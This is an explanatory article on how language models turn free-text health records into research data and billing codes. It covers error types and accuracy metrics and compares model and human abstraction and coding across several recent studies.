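# Using language models to turn health records into data: when the output is good enough for billing and research but not for clinical decisions

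## How health records become data and how errors are counted

An electronic health record is the digital file of a patient's care. Part of it is structured data, which means fixed fields with defined values, such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory results, and admission dates. The rest is free text, including doctors' and nurses' notes, radiology and pathology reports, referral letters, and hospital discharge summaries. Software can sort and count structured data directly, but free text must go through extraction first, which means reading it and filling in fields from it. For decades, trained people have done this by hand, following written rules, in a process called chart abstraction. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it in a fraction of the time.

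When people judge what data extracted from health records by language models are good for, they tend to rank the uses by risk. Livieratos, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 studies in *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* and advised using models for lower-risk tasks before high-stakes decision support. Similarly, some studies of extraction conclude that the output is good enough for billing or research but not for decisions about a patient. Testing that ranking requires some knowledge of how the data are produced and how researchers count the errors in them.

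Free text persists partly because clinicians prefer it. *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records* (2024) describes a long conflict between health workers, who find structured entry cumbersome and of little daily use, and administrators and software engineers, who want data they can analyse. Codes also lose detail. In an example from a UK study, *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (2020), the codes are "neuropathic pain" and "insomnia", while the doctor's free text describes a shooting pain in the upper right leg that disturbs the patient's sleep.

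Papers often repeat that 80% of health-record data is unstructured. *The Revival of the Notes Field* (2019) called the figure an unproven conjecture, and Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, traced it to business data. They also compared notes with codes in the records of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. Dictionary-based software picked medical concepts out of the notes and looked for a similar coded entry in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the concepts had one, while 42% of all coded entries and 75% of coded diagnoses had a match in the text. The software counted every medical term it recognised, important or not, so the codes aren't necessarily missing 87% of what matters, but they do leave out much of the record.

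Several groups want the contents of the notes in fixed fields. Billing offices need codes. Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and many countries use them to assign each hospital stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which sets the payment. Researchers need a table with one row per patient. Registries, which are ongoing databases on one disease or procedure, need every hospital to answer the same questions in the same way. The American College of Cardiology's registry of heart-catheter procedures covers more than 1,600 US hospitals, and Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 232 of the registry's questions in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. Doctors need facts about the one patient in front of them, such as the current dose of a drug.

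Researchers can avoid reading charts by using existing billing codes, but the codes can be wrong. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025) selected 100 patients whose codes indicated a traumatic spinal cord injury. Experts then read the charts, which took about 30 minutes each. The paper reports that only 51% of the patients had the injury, though the counts in its results add up to 61. With either figure, a large part of the sample in a study that relied on the codes alone would have been patients without the injury.

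### From a note to a row in a table

Take an invented note from an outpatient clinic:

> 12 March 2026. 67-year-old woman, follow-up. Small left-sided stroke about ten years ago, no weakness now. Type 2 diabetes, takes metformin 500 mg twice a day. Also on a statin. Mother had a heart attack at 59. Denies chest pain. Kidney function a little down on last bloods.

A research team wants to know whether this patient has diabetes, whether she has had a heart attack or a stroke, the date of any stroke, which drugs she takes and at what dose, and the stage of any chronic kidney disease (doctors grade it from 1 to 5).

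The first step is to select documents, because this note may be one of several hundred. Klusty and colleagues point out that a patient's notes can run to several million tokens (pieces of words), far more than their model could process at once. Their software turned each report and the search terms for each condition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then kept the reports whose numbers were close to those of the search terms.

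Some notes on the right subject are more trustworthy than others. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months spent building an extraction tool with seven cancer research teams, using GPT-5 mini. One doctor took the date of a diagnosis only from the pathology specimen or the operation, never from a colleague's note. Another found two conflicting cancer stages in a single pathology report, one in the diagnostic section and one in the clinical history, and knew at once which to use. Doctors also copy old text into new notes, so the remark about kidney function above could be two years old. In the pilot by Matheson and colleagues, there were on average 89 documents that might hold the answer to a question about a patient's history, and the model classified fewer than half of them as usable. For the main test, abstractors (people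 who do chart abstraction) chose which documents to give the model for each question.

The second step is to write the prompt, the model's written instructions. Matheson and colleagues gave the registry's exact definition of each question, the allowed answers where there was a fixed list, and an instruction to answer when confident and decline otherwise. Klusty and colleagues traced many of their model's disagreements with the experts to loosely worded definitions, for example of how severe a spinal injury had to be. Stricter criteria raised both of their main scores. For the invented note, the prompt should specify whether old strokes and relatives' illnesses count.

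Next, the prompt sets the output format, usually JSON, which is plain text with named fields that other software can read. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 100 notes. For each item, the model returned a label, a yes or no, a supporting passage from the note, an optional detail and an optional warning. In the invented case, one item would have the label "stroke", the value "yes", the supporting passage "small left-sided stroke about ten years ago", the detail "2016" and a warning that the year is approximate.

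The output then goes through automatic checks. According to Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, these usually test whether the output fits the required form, whether the required fields have values, and whether the values are within range and agree with each other. A person reviews the cases that fail. Software can also tidy the output at this stage, as long as the meaning stays the same. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, would let it change "Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia", but not "simple schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia", which alters the diagnosis. The checks don't test whether the note supports a value, so they would reject a kidney disease stage of 7 but accept a stage of 3, even if the note supported neither.

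Different notes yield different answers, so the last step is to combine them into one value per patient and store it. Klusty and colleagues combined them with fixed rules and stored the results in REDCap, a database system for clinical research. Such rules are harder to write than they look. One of the doctors working with Sivaraman and colleagues expected cancer stage to be a simple item, but it was among the hardest, because stage changes over time and different specialists describe it differently. The database should also record how each value was produced. Chen and colleagues want a log of the model version, the prompt version and every human correction. The pipeline in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) returned each value with a citation of its source, so that a reviewer could check it quickly.

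### Kinds of error

Here is the form for the invented note, with one thing gone wrong in each row.

| Field | Right entry | Faulty entry | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 2 diabetes | yes | blank | omission |
| Statin | dose not stated | atorvastatin 40 mg | invention |
| Metformin | 500 mg twice a day | 500 mg once a day | wrong attribute |
| First stroke | about 2016 | March 2026 | wrong date |
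| Heart attack | not mentioned | yes | wrong person |
| Kidney disease stage | not stated | stage 3 | vague entry forced into a category |

A misread denial, such as "chest pain: yes" for this patient, belongs with the inventions in its effect, though its cause is different.

Invented facts get the most public attention, but they seem to be fairly rare in extraction. Sivaraman and colleagues saw none in their seven projects, although their doctors spot-checked the output rather than counting errors in a fixed sample. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026), the model invented or misassigned a dose in 6 of 300 charts and failed to extract a needed value in 22. But false entries can outnumber omissions. In *MedError* (2025), Liu, Fu and colleagues sorted 1,187 errors from the notes of three hospitals and counted 707 false entries and 480 omissions.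 The most common causes were facts that the note only implied, denials, and mentions that the rules should have excluded. Those errors came from older language software, so the mix may differ for current models.

Language models have had trouble with dates in several studies. Matheson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the harder registry questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones. Accuracy was 96% on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, but 62% on when something happened. It was 20% for the time of arrival at the hospital, since the ambulance handover, the triage note and the nursing intake can each record a different time. The test covered only 25 patients and four timing questions, so the 62% is a rough estimate. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. A test on radiation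 oncology forms, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026), found 98% accuracy for the planned start of treatment and 17% for the date of one follow-up assessment. Vague wording in the records causes some of the errors. Where a doctor had written "about a decade ago", the experts working with Klusty and colleagues entered an approximate year, but the program left the field empty, which counted as a miss.

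Forced entries arise where the form requires more precision than the doctor gave. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic breast cancer reports and found few false entries (21 in 864 cases), which typically came from vague or generic wording. The natural remedy is to let the model decline to answer, but models seldom do. Matheson and colleagues' model declined 43 times in 4,214. When asked to pick the reason for a patient's visit to the catheter laboratory from a list of codes, it answered for all 25 patients and was right for 3.

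### Counting the errors

The usual scores come from a comparison with a reference standard, the set of answers that experts have settled on. These are the counts Klusty and colleagues got for stroke in 100 patients, with the open model QwQ-32B:

| | Experts: stroke | Experts: no stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: stroke | 3 | 11 |
| Model: no stroke | 3 | 83 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right (86 of 100, or 86%). Precision is the share of the model's positive findings that are correct (3 of 14, or 21%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model found (3 of 6, or 50%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model left unmarked (83 of 94, or 88%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 30%.

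The 86% sounds respectable. A program that answered "no stroke" for everybody would have scored 94% and found no one.

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who truly have the condition. Suppose a model has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and runs on 1,000 records. If 30% of the patients have the condition, the model finds 270 of the 300 and wrongly marks 35 of the other 700. Precision is 270 of 305, about 89%. If 5% have it, the model finds 45 of 50 and wrongly marks about 48 of the other 950, so precision falls to about 49%. The model hasn't changed at all. In general,

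precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The same study by Klusty and colleagues shows this on real charts. The model's specificity was lower for spinal cord injury (74%) than for stroke. Its precision for spinal cord injury was still 84%, because 61 of the 100 patients had the injury, while only 6 had had a stroke. A model's precision at a specialist clinic is therefore a poor guide to its precision across a whole hospital.

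A model can have high recall but low precision. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, ran several open models on the notes of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had an average recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.4, so it found nearly every condition, but most of the conditions it reported were wrong. Llama-3-70B had a similar recall of 0.96 and a higher precision of 0.7.

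A table of this kind has no separate cell for a wrong dose or a wrong date, and researchers handle these errors in different ways. Klusty and colleagues compared only the year of a date, while Matheson and colleagues counted a partial match as correct. Scores also depend on how answers are averaged. Matheson and colleagues' model scored 89.6% over all answers but 84.0% when each question had equal weight, because the easy questions applied to more patients. Two studies that both report "90% accuracy" may therefore have measured different things.

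### The human comparison

People who read charts also make mistakes. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 and found an error rate of 6.57% for people abstracting medical records, compared with 0.29% for people typing data into a computer once. Individual results for abstraction ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%. In the radiation oncology test, about 7.5% of the values that staff had entered in routine work were also mismatched, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been staff errors. Klusty and colleagues had experts recheck some of the model's "false" findings, and a few turned out to be real events that the annotators had missed.

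So the fair comparison for a model is a trained abstractor with the same records, not perfection. Good abstractors are still hard to match. In the heart registry study, the two certified abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before they discussed the rest, while the model exactly matched their final answers on 87%. Two people can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

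None of these scores reflects how much harm a particular mistake does. Saha and Edgcomb put recall first when the task was to find notes that mention self-harm, because a miss could leave a patient in crisis without help. They gave precision more weight when the task was to find missed antipsychotic doses, because false alarms waste clinicians' time. The harm done by the errors in the invented note also depends on how the data is used. Dating a stroke 2026 instead of 2016 does no harm in a study that records only whether a patient has ever had one, but it makes the record unusable in a study of survival after stroke. A doctor considering a clot-dissolving drug could make opposite decisions depending on whether the stroke was last month or ten years ago. The mother's heart attack, entered as the patient's own, could add a diagnosis to a bill, put the patient in the wrong group of a study,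 or change her treatment. Whether a model is good enough for a given use therefore depends on which errors matter for that use and how often the model makes them.

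## A cancer study that called 82 percent accuracy sufficient for research

In a University of Tennessee paper, *Cancer Diagnosis Categorization in Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Hashtarkhani, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had five language models sort cancer diagnoses into groups. The best got about 82% of the free-text entries right. They concluded that such performance levels "appear sufficient for administrative and research use", but that high-stakes clinical decisions would need "robust human oversight".

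The team wanted to use the groups to predict which patients would miss radiotherapy sessions, since cancer type is an obvious predictor. They had records of 3,456 patients from one hospital in Knoxville, from 2017 to 2021. Most had an ICD code for their cancer, but 720 had only free text from a treatment plan form. Some entries are clear, such as "66-year-old male with metastatic esophageal adenocarcinoma". Others are less clear, such as "b/1 GBM" (GBM is glioblastoma, a brain tumour), "left RMT", or just "pelvis".

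Two oncologists helped draw up 14 categories. Eleven were for parts of the body or types of tissue, and the other three were "Benign", "Metastasis" (cancer that has spread from where it began) and "Unknown". After removing duplicates, the team had 762 diagnoses to sort. Of these, 326 were the standard descriptions attached to ICD codes and 436 were free text. The oncologists' classification was the reference standard.

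Four of the models were general-purpose and worked from a short written prompt. The fifth, BioBERT, is a smaller, older kind of model trained on biomedical text. It can't follow a prompt, so the team trained it on the sorting task. The paper describes no separate set of training examples, and if BioBERT was tested on the same descriptions it learned from, its scores are too high. Hashtarkhani and colleagues submitted the paper in January 2025, so all five models are now about two years old or more.

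| Model | ICD descriptions, accuracy | ICD descriptions, F1 | Free text, accuracy | Free text, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 81.2% | 81.9% | 71.8% |
| BioBERT | 90.8% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | 61.6% | 75.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.0% | 70.2% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 77.6% | 64.5% | 64.2% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o and BioBERT are about equally accurate, but their F1 scores for free text differ by ten points. The paper reports a "weighted macro" F1, which is an average over the categories. The name is confusing because "weighted" normally means that common categories count for more, while "macro" means that all categories count the same. Under either definition, an F1 this far below the accuracy suggests that the models did much worse in some categories than in others.

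The paper's discussion gives free-text F1 scores that differ from those in the results table. It reports 82.2% for GPT-4o and 84.2% for BioBERT and describes the two as closely matched. BioBERT's 84.2% is its score on the ICD descriptions, so someone probably copied it from the wrong column. GPT-4o's 82.2% isn't in the results table, and the abstract agrees with the table. The error matters because the closing section repeats the higher figures as evidence that general-purpose models handle free text well. In the table, F1 was lower on free text than on ICD descriptions by 9 points for GPT-4o and 23 for BioBERT.

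### Which entries went wrong

GPT-4o misclassified about 79 of the 436 free-text entries. Its most common mistake was to classify a metastasis as lung cancer, which it did 14 times. Gemini made the same mistake 25 times.

The prompt probably caused some of the errors. The oncologists had decided that any metastatic cancer belonged under "Metastasis", wherever in the body it was. The published prompt omits this rule and instructs the model to pick the closest match when a description fits several categories. A phrase like "lung mets from colon" (an invented example) fits at least two, and a model without the oncologists' rule could reasonably choose lung.

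Adding the rule might not have been enough, though. The prompt did tell GPT-4o to classify benign tumours as "Benign" regardless of location, but it still put ten benign ICD descriptions under the central nervous system and two under soft tissue. Those 12 errors were more than a third of the 32 benign descriptions in the dataset. The team's explanation is that many descriptions of benign tumours don't include the word "benign".

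The other frequent mistake on free text was the forced entry, which also occurred in the heart registry test. GPT-4o classified nine entries as breast cancer that the oncologists had marked "Unknown" because they were too vague to classify. It did this even though "Unknown" was an allowed answer and the prompt included instructions for when to use it.

### Sufficient for which study

The paper doesn't specify what error rate would be too high for research, and it doesn't analyze the sorted data to see whether the errors change a result. Without either, the paper doesn't support its claim that 82 percent accuracy is sufficient.

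The conclusion about administrative use is weaker than the one about research. The team argues from the 91% accuracy on ICD descriptions that models could support billing with little manual work. But in this test, the model was given the description of a code somebody had already assigned and sorted it into one of 14 groups. Billing requires reading a patient's notes and choosing one or more of tens of thousands of codes, a task that has been tested separately.

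Whether 82 percent accuracy is enough for research depends on the study. Suppose a researcher looking for lung cancer patients collects the free-text entries that GPT-4o labelled as lung. At least 14 of those are metastases. At most 67 are correct, because the oncologists put only 67 different descriptions under lung in the entire dataset, including ICD codes. So at least 17% of the entries (14 of 81) are wrong. The true share must be higher, since some of the 67 are ICD descriptions, and other kinds of entry may also have been mislabelled as lung. For breast cancer, at least 28% of the free-text labels are wrong, because there are only 23 breast descriptions in all and nine "Unknown" entries were misfiled as breast.

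Now suppose the researcher wants to know the mix of cancers across the whole hospital. If the 18% error rate on free-text entries also applied to the patients they describe, about 130 of the 720 patients without an ICD code would be in the wrong group. That is under 4% of all 3,456 patients, which many descriptive studies could accept.

Two assumptions lower that figure. One is that the other 2,736 patients are all in the right group. If GPT-4o had sorted them too, at its 9% error rate on ICD descriptions, about 250 more would be wrong and the total would be about 11%. A person could avoid those extra errors by sorting the code descriptions once and keeping the list, since there are only 326.

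There is also no reason to assume that errors fall evenly across patients. The study scored accuracy on distinct descriptions, and some descriptions cover many more patients than others. All 304 prostate cancer patients share three descriptions. If a model had misread the most common one, it could have misclassified up to 302 patients while its accuracy fell by only one item in 762. By contrast, the 35 "Unknown" descriptions cover 46 patients, so the nine that GPT-4o called breast cancer represent at most 20 people. Those nine mistakes make up more than a quarter of the free-text breast labels, but the patients they represent equal only 2% to 4% of the 539 real breast cancer patients.

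*Leveraging Centralized Health System Data Management and Large Language Model–Based Data Preprocessing* (Kumsa, Brett and colleagues, 2025), the team's study of missed radiotherapy, came out four weeks after the sorting paper and included 2,130 patients from the same hospital. GPT-4 sorted the cancer types where there was no ICD code, and the same two oncologists checked the results by hand before the analysis. This is the only research use of such labels that the group has published, and it doesn't show whether unchecked labels would have been good enough.

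That study also shows how few errors it can take. Its largest effect was for genitourinary cancers (cancers of the urinary and male reproductive organs, with prostate cancer in a group of its own). Only 28 patients were in that group. Ten of them missed five or more days of treatment and twelve missed one day at most. Among breast cancer patients the numbers were 20 and 424. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a long interruption in the two groups, is

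(10 ÷ 12) ÷ (20 ÷ 424) ≈ 17.7,

or 15.6 after Kumsa and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Suppose that three of the ten had really been prostate patients whom the model had filed one group over. The ratio would be (7 ÷ 12) ÷ (20 ÷ 424), about 12.4. Three patients are 0.14% of the study. The finding would survive, since 12.4 is still a very large ratio, but its size would be off by almost a third, and an accuracy score for the whole dataset would barely register the mistake.

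### Newer tests with higher scores

Scores have risen considerably since then. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), Chen, Maddali and colleagues tested 12 models on notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a family of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models answered ten yes/no questions about each of 100 patients, such as whether the patient had sarcoidosis or had been hospitalized for breathing trouble. Three specialists answered the same questions separately, then agreed on final answers, which became the reference standard.

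OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did best, with 97.5%. GPT-4o, which scored 82% on the Tennessee free text, scored 95.5%. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but most of the gap must come from the task. A yes/no question leaves less room for error than 14 categories, and the Stanford notes were full clinic notes with a median length of about 1,800 words, rather than fragments like "left RMT". The prompts were also far more careful. Simple questions did poorly at first, so a specialist rewrote them over three to five rounds on ten practice patients, until GPT-4o made no mistakes. The final prompt for "does the patient have interstitial lung disease" has about a dozen rules, including which section of the note to use when two sections disagree.

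Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 95.5%, perhaps because the team had tuned the prompts on GPT-4o. A research group that changes models halfway through a project would have to repeat its accuracy test.

The Stanford team also asked two of the models to sort the patients into seven types of lung disease, which is closer to the Tennessee task. Accuracy fell to 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The team hadn't put this prompt through the rounds of revision, so a better one might close some of the gap. Both models identified all 17 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the best-known of these diseases, and labelled nobody else with it. Their output would therefore have been as good as the specialists' for a study of that disease alone, though 17 patients is a small sample. A study comparing all seven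 types would have had about one patient in eleven in the wrong group, even using the larger model.

Errors also add up across a row of data. If each answer is 97.5% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers for a patient are right is 0.975 to the tenth power, or 78%, so more than a fifth of patients would have at least one wrong field. This accumulation is harmless in a study that uses one field at a time, but it's a problem in a study that selects patients by five or six criteria at once.

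The specialists averaged 96.2%, which is why the paper describes the top models as reaching human-level accuracy. The team acknowledges that the specialists' score is inflated, because each was graded against a consensus that he or she had helped to form. The question with the most errors was whether breathing symptoms had got worse, where models mostly scored between 80% and 90%. Some notes recorded more coughing in the history but "clinically stable" in the assessment, often because doctors had copied text from older notes. The specialists disagreed over those notes too, and a better model could not resolve the contradictions.

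Whether a model is "human-level" also depends on which people it is compared with. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, two residents, a fellow and a medical student filled in database fields by reading charts, and 68% of their entries matched the reference standard. Google's MedGemma 3 on its own scored 69% on a similar list of fields. By that comparison the model had reached human level, even though about three in ten of its entries were wrong.

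The highest score comes from simulated records. *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 invented discharge summaries for patients with complicated liver disease. The model filled in 45 fields for each summary, 2,250 in all, and made 17 errors, for an accuracy of 99.24%. Two errors were serious enough to affect treatment, and in both the model named the wrong cause of the liver disease in a patient who had several possible causes.

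The paper reports those two errors as under 0.1% of the data, which is a useful measure for maintaining a database, but a doctor needs to know how many patients are affected. If the two errors fell in different summaries, 2 of the 50 patients, or 4%, had a record that could have led to the wrong treatment. With so few patients, the true rate could be below 1% or above 10%. Real charts are also likely to be harder to process than test summaries written to imitate them, however careful the imitation.

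With 17 errors in 2,250 fields instead of 79 in 436, a team can spend its checking time on the few fields that matter most, and studies that were too expensive to do by hand become possible. But the remaining errors may still be in the field a study depends on. A team can check by running the study twice, once with the model's data and once with the experts'.

*Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records* (Dickerson, McClure and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the charts of 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford. The cases were hard, with a median of more than 3,100 pages of text per chart and seven successive lines of treatment (a line is a drug or combination that a patient takes until the doctors stop or change it). The team set its thresholds beforehand. For most fields, at least two models had to agree with an oncologist more than 90% of the time,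 a figure the team called arbitrary. For drug treatment, the hardest part, the standard was how well a second oncologist agreed with the first.

The two best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at least 90% on each of the other 13 fields. For drugs, the team scored the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number on either. Compared with the first oncologist's list, the second oncologist's scored 0.95 and the models' scored 0.91 and 0.90. On exact lines of treatment, the second oncologist scored 0.86 and the models 0.77 and 0.73. Research coordinators, who often do this work in practice, had scored well below the models, with 0.70 on drugs and 0.53 on lines. Together, the two models missed six cases in which the cancer had come back near its original site, and recorded a distant metastasis in all six.

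The study also compared survival results across the datasets, which the Tennessee paper did not do. Median survival was 78.2 months in the experts' dataset and in both models' datasets. Patients whose cancer was stage 4 at diagnosis died at 2.80 times the rate of other patients in the experts' data, and at 2.85 and 2.58 times the rate in the models' data. For these two questions, the models' data would have worked as well as the experts'.

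The results were less consistent on a third question. Dickerson and colleagues compared survival between patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors and those whose tumours had them. The hazard ratio, which is how much faster deaths occur in one group than in the other, was 1.86 in the experts' data (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93), and 1.66 (0.91 to 3.00) and 1.60 (0.87 to 2.91) in the two models' data. The estimates are close, and a test found no significant difference between them, though with 100 patients it would miss all but large differences. But both models' intervals include 1, the value for no difference in survival. A researcher using the experts' data would have reported that receptor status affects survival, but would have had to call the result inconclusive using either model's data, even though the best model agreed with the oncologists on receptor status in 99% of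 patients. Statisticians have methods for correcting a result like this when experts have checked a sample of the records.

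## Billing codes with and without a human coder

The Tennessee team's other intended use was billing, which requires an exact code for each condition that mattered during a hospital stay. These codes determine the hospital's payment.

When a patient goes home, a coder reads the discharge diagnoses, progress notes and test results, and the operative report if there was surgery. The coder enters one code for the main diagnosis and others for complications, other illnesses and procedures. Software called a grouper combines these codes with details such as the patient's age and sex, and assigns the stay to one DRG. Each DRG has a weight, and the payment is that weight times a fixed rate. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) gives Taiwan's rate as 53,632 New Taiwan dollars, so a stay with a weight of 1.5 brings in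 about 80,000. The US system also splits DRGs by severity, so one extra code for a complication can move a stay into a higher-paid tier.

In Germany, the surgeon enters the procedure codes, the hospital's professional coders refine them, and the health insurers' medical service reviews them before payment, according to *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*. Certified coders in Taiwan take an average of 22 minutes to code an inpatient record, according to Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*.

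### Close, but wrong on a claim

Taiwan uses ICD-10-CM, the American version of the ICD. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, count about 72,000 billable codes in it. The codes form a tree, and only those with no subdivisions are valid on a bill. For example, M62.83, "muscle spasm", is too general to bill, but M62.830, "muscle spasm of back", is acceptable.

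Neighbouring codes often differ in one detail. I11.0 means heart disease caused by high blood pressure with heart failure, and I11.9 means the same disease without heart failure. M25.561 is pain in the right knee, and M25.562 is pain in the left. A researcher counting patients with heart disease or knee pain could accept either code in each pair. On a claim, the wrong code from the first pair misstates how sick the patient is, and the wrong code from the second gives the wrong knee.

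Coders also follow rules that have little to do with medicine. They leave out a symptom when a diagnosis on the same claim explains it. For example, they don't code difficulty walking if a displaced disc accounts for it. In US outpatient clinics, they code only confirmed diagnoses. They code a past illness only if it affected the current stay, so Dai and colleagues warn that a model that relies on the medical history section may cause overbilling.

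Older chatbots often got diagnosis codes wrong. *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (HCC Buddy, 2026), from a news and tools site for medical coders, summarises a test from the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini coded 90 hand-surgery charts and got 91.5% of the procedure codes right but only 23.9% of the diagnosis codes. The most common mistake in diagnosis codes was a wrong or missing side of the body. Carpal tunnel syndrome alone has separate codes for right, left, both and unspecified. The procedure score was higher partly because the charts covered only three operations.

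### From recalling codes to choosing them

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study in this field. It tested models on more than 27,000 codes from a year of records at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Each model received the official description of a code and had to supply the code. GPT-4 did best, with exact matches for 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes, 45.9% of codes from the older ICD-9-CM, and 49.8% of CPT codes (Current Procedural Terminology, the American codes for procedures). Llama 2 matched between 1% and 3%. About 13% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes were real codes but too vague to bill.

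This was a memory test that used no patients' notes. In Mount Sinai's press release *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), the researchers cautioned that models might do worse on real records. They might also do better, because common codes are easier. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted towards those the hospitals used most, 78% of GPT-4's answers had the same or nearly the same meaning as the correct code. Hospitals also have no reason to make a model recall codes when software can look them up.

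Language models choose codes much more accurately when they can look them up. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on 437 short phrases from Brazilian primary care. A search engine first found likely codes from a classification for general practice, and the model picked one. Twenty-eight of the models had an F1 score above 0.8. The task was easy by billing standards, because each phrase named the problem and the model didn't have to find it in a long record.

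Yuan and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, applied a related idea to whole outpatient notes, using a three-step method. Two experts coded each of 207 notes and settled their disagreements. The team used 120 of the notes for testing, 67 for training and 20 for development.

1. **Generate.** The model reads the note and lists the codes it thinks apply.
2. **Expand.** For each code, software collects its neighbours from the official ICD lists. These are codes with the same parent or grandparent in the tree, and codes one or two cross-references away in the index. The result is usually a few dozen candidates.
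3. **Verify.** The model reads the note again, with the descriptions of the candidates, and picks the best match.

In one case, the first step produced the code for right knee pain for a patient whose left knee hurt. The expansion added the code for the left knee, and the model chose it. When the correct code was certain to be on the combined list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 82% of the time from descriptions alone.

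The F1 scores for the whole process, in percent, were lower:

| Model | Generated codes | After verification | If the choice were always right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, trained on 67 notes | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD, an older model built for coding | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

The table shows that training on 67 coded notes raised Haiku's score by about 15 points and verification added less than one, although the paper's introduction credits verification with up to 16. Verification helped models with low starting scores more, and did nothing for Sonnet, which a detailed prompt had already raised from 39.8 to 55.6. Even a perfect verifier would have reached only 67.3, the limit shown in the last column, because the right code was often far from the model's first guess. Searching nearby codes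 also cannot fix some errors, such as when one model misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, the test for diabetes, and coded the patient as diabetic.

Training on more data gives higher scores. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, trained the open model Llama 3 70B on invented notes and raised its F1 for exact ICD-10-CM codes from 0.18 to 0.70. Its F1 for broad categories reached 0.86, which means many of the remaining errors were wrong codes within the right category. The same generator produced the training and test notes, and real notes are likely to be harder.

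A hospital's mix of patients can also inflate a score. South Australia's public hospitals are testing a coding tool called CODEXA, and *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* reports an F1 of 71% across all stays. Many of those stays are for routine kidney dialysis, which software codes automatically. Without the dialysis stays, the score falls to about 58%.

Invented codes have become a smaller problem. In *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments*, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 coded 33 orthopaedic procedure notes without inventing any codes, but they often chose the wrong ones. Measured against the codes two surgeons had assigned to 28 of the notes, Claude scored an F1 of 66%, Gemini 62% and GPT-5.2 57%.

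### How good are the human coders?

Human coders also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite error rates between 3% and 30%, depending on the complexity of the case, and agreement between coders as low as 60% to 80% on complex cases. Cook and colleagues cite a median accuracy near 80%. Results can be worse where coding isn't a separate profession. In Scandinavia, junior doctors usually do the coding and medical secretaries check it, according to Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. Swedish authorities found that 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were coded wrongly. Norway's auditor general found up to 40% wrong among selected lung patients.

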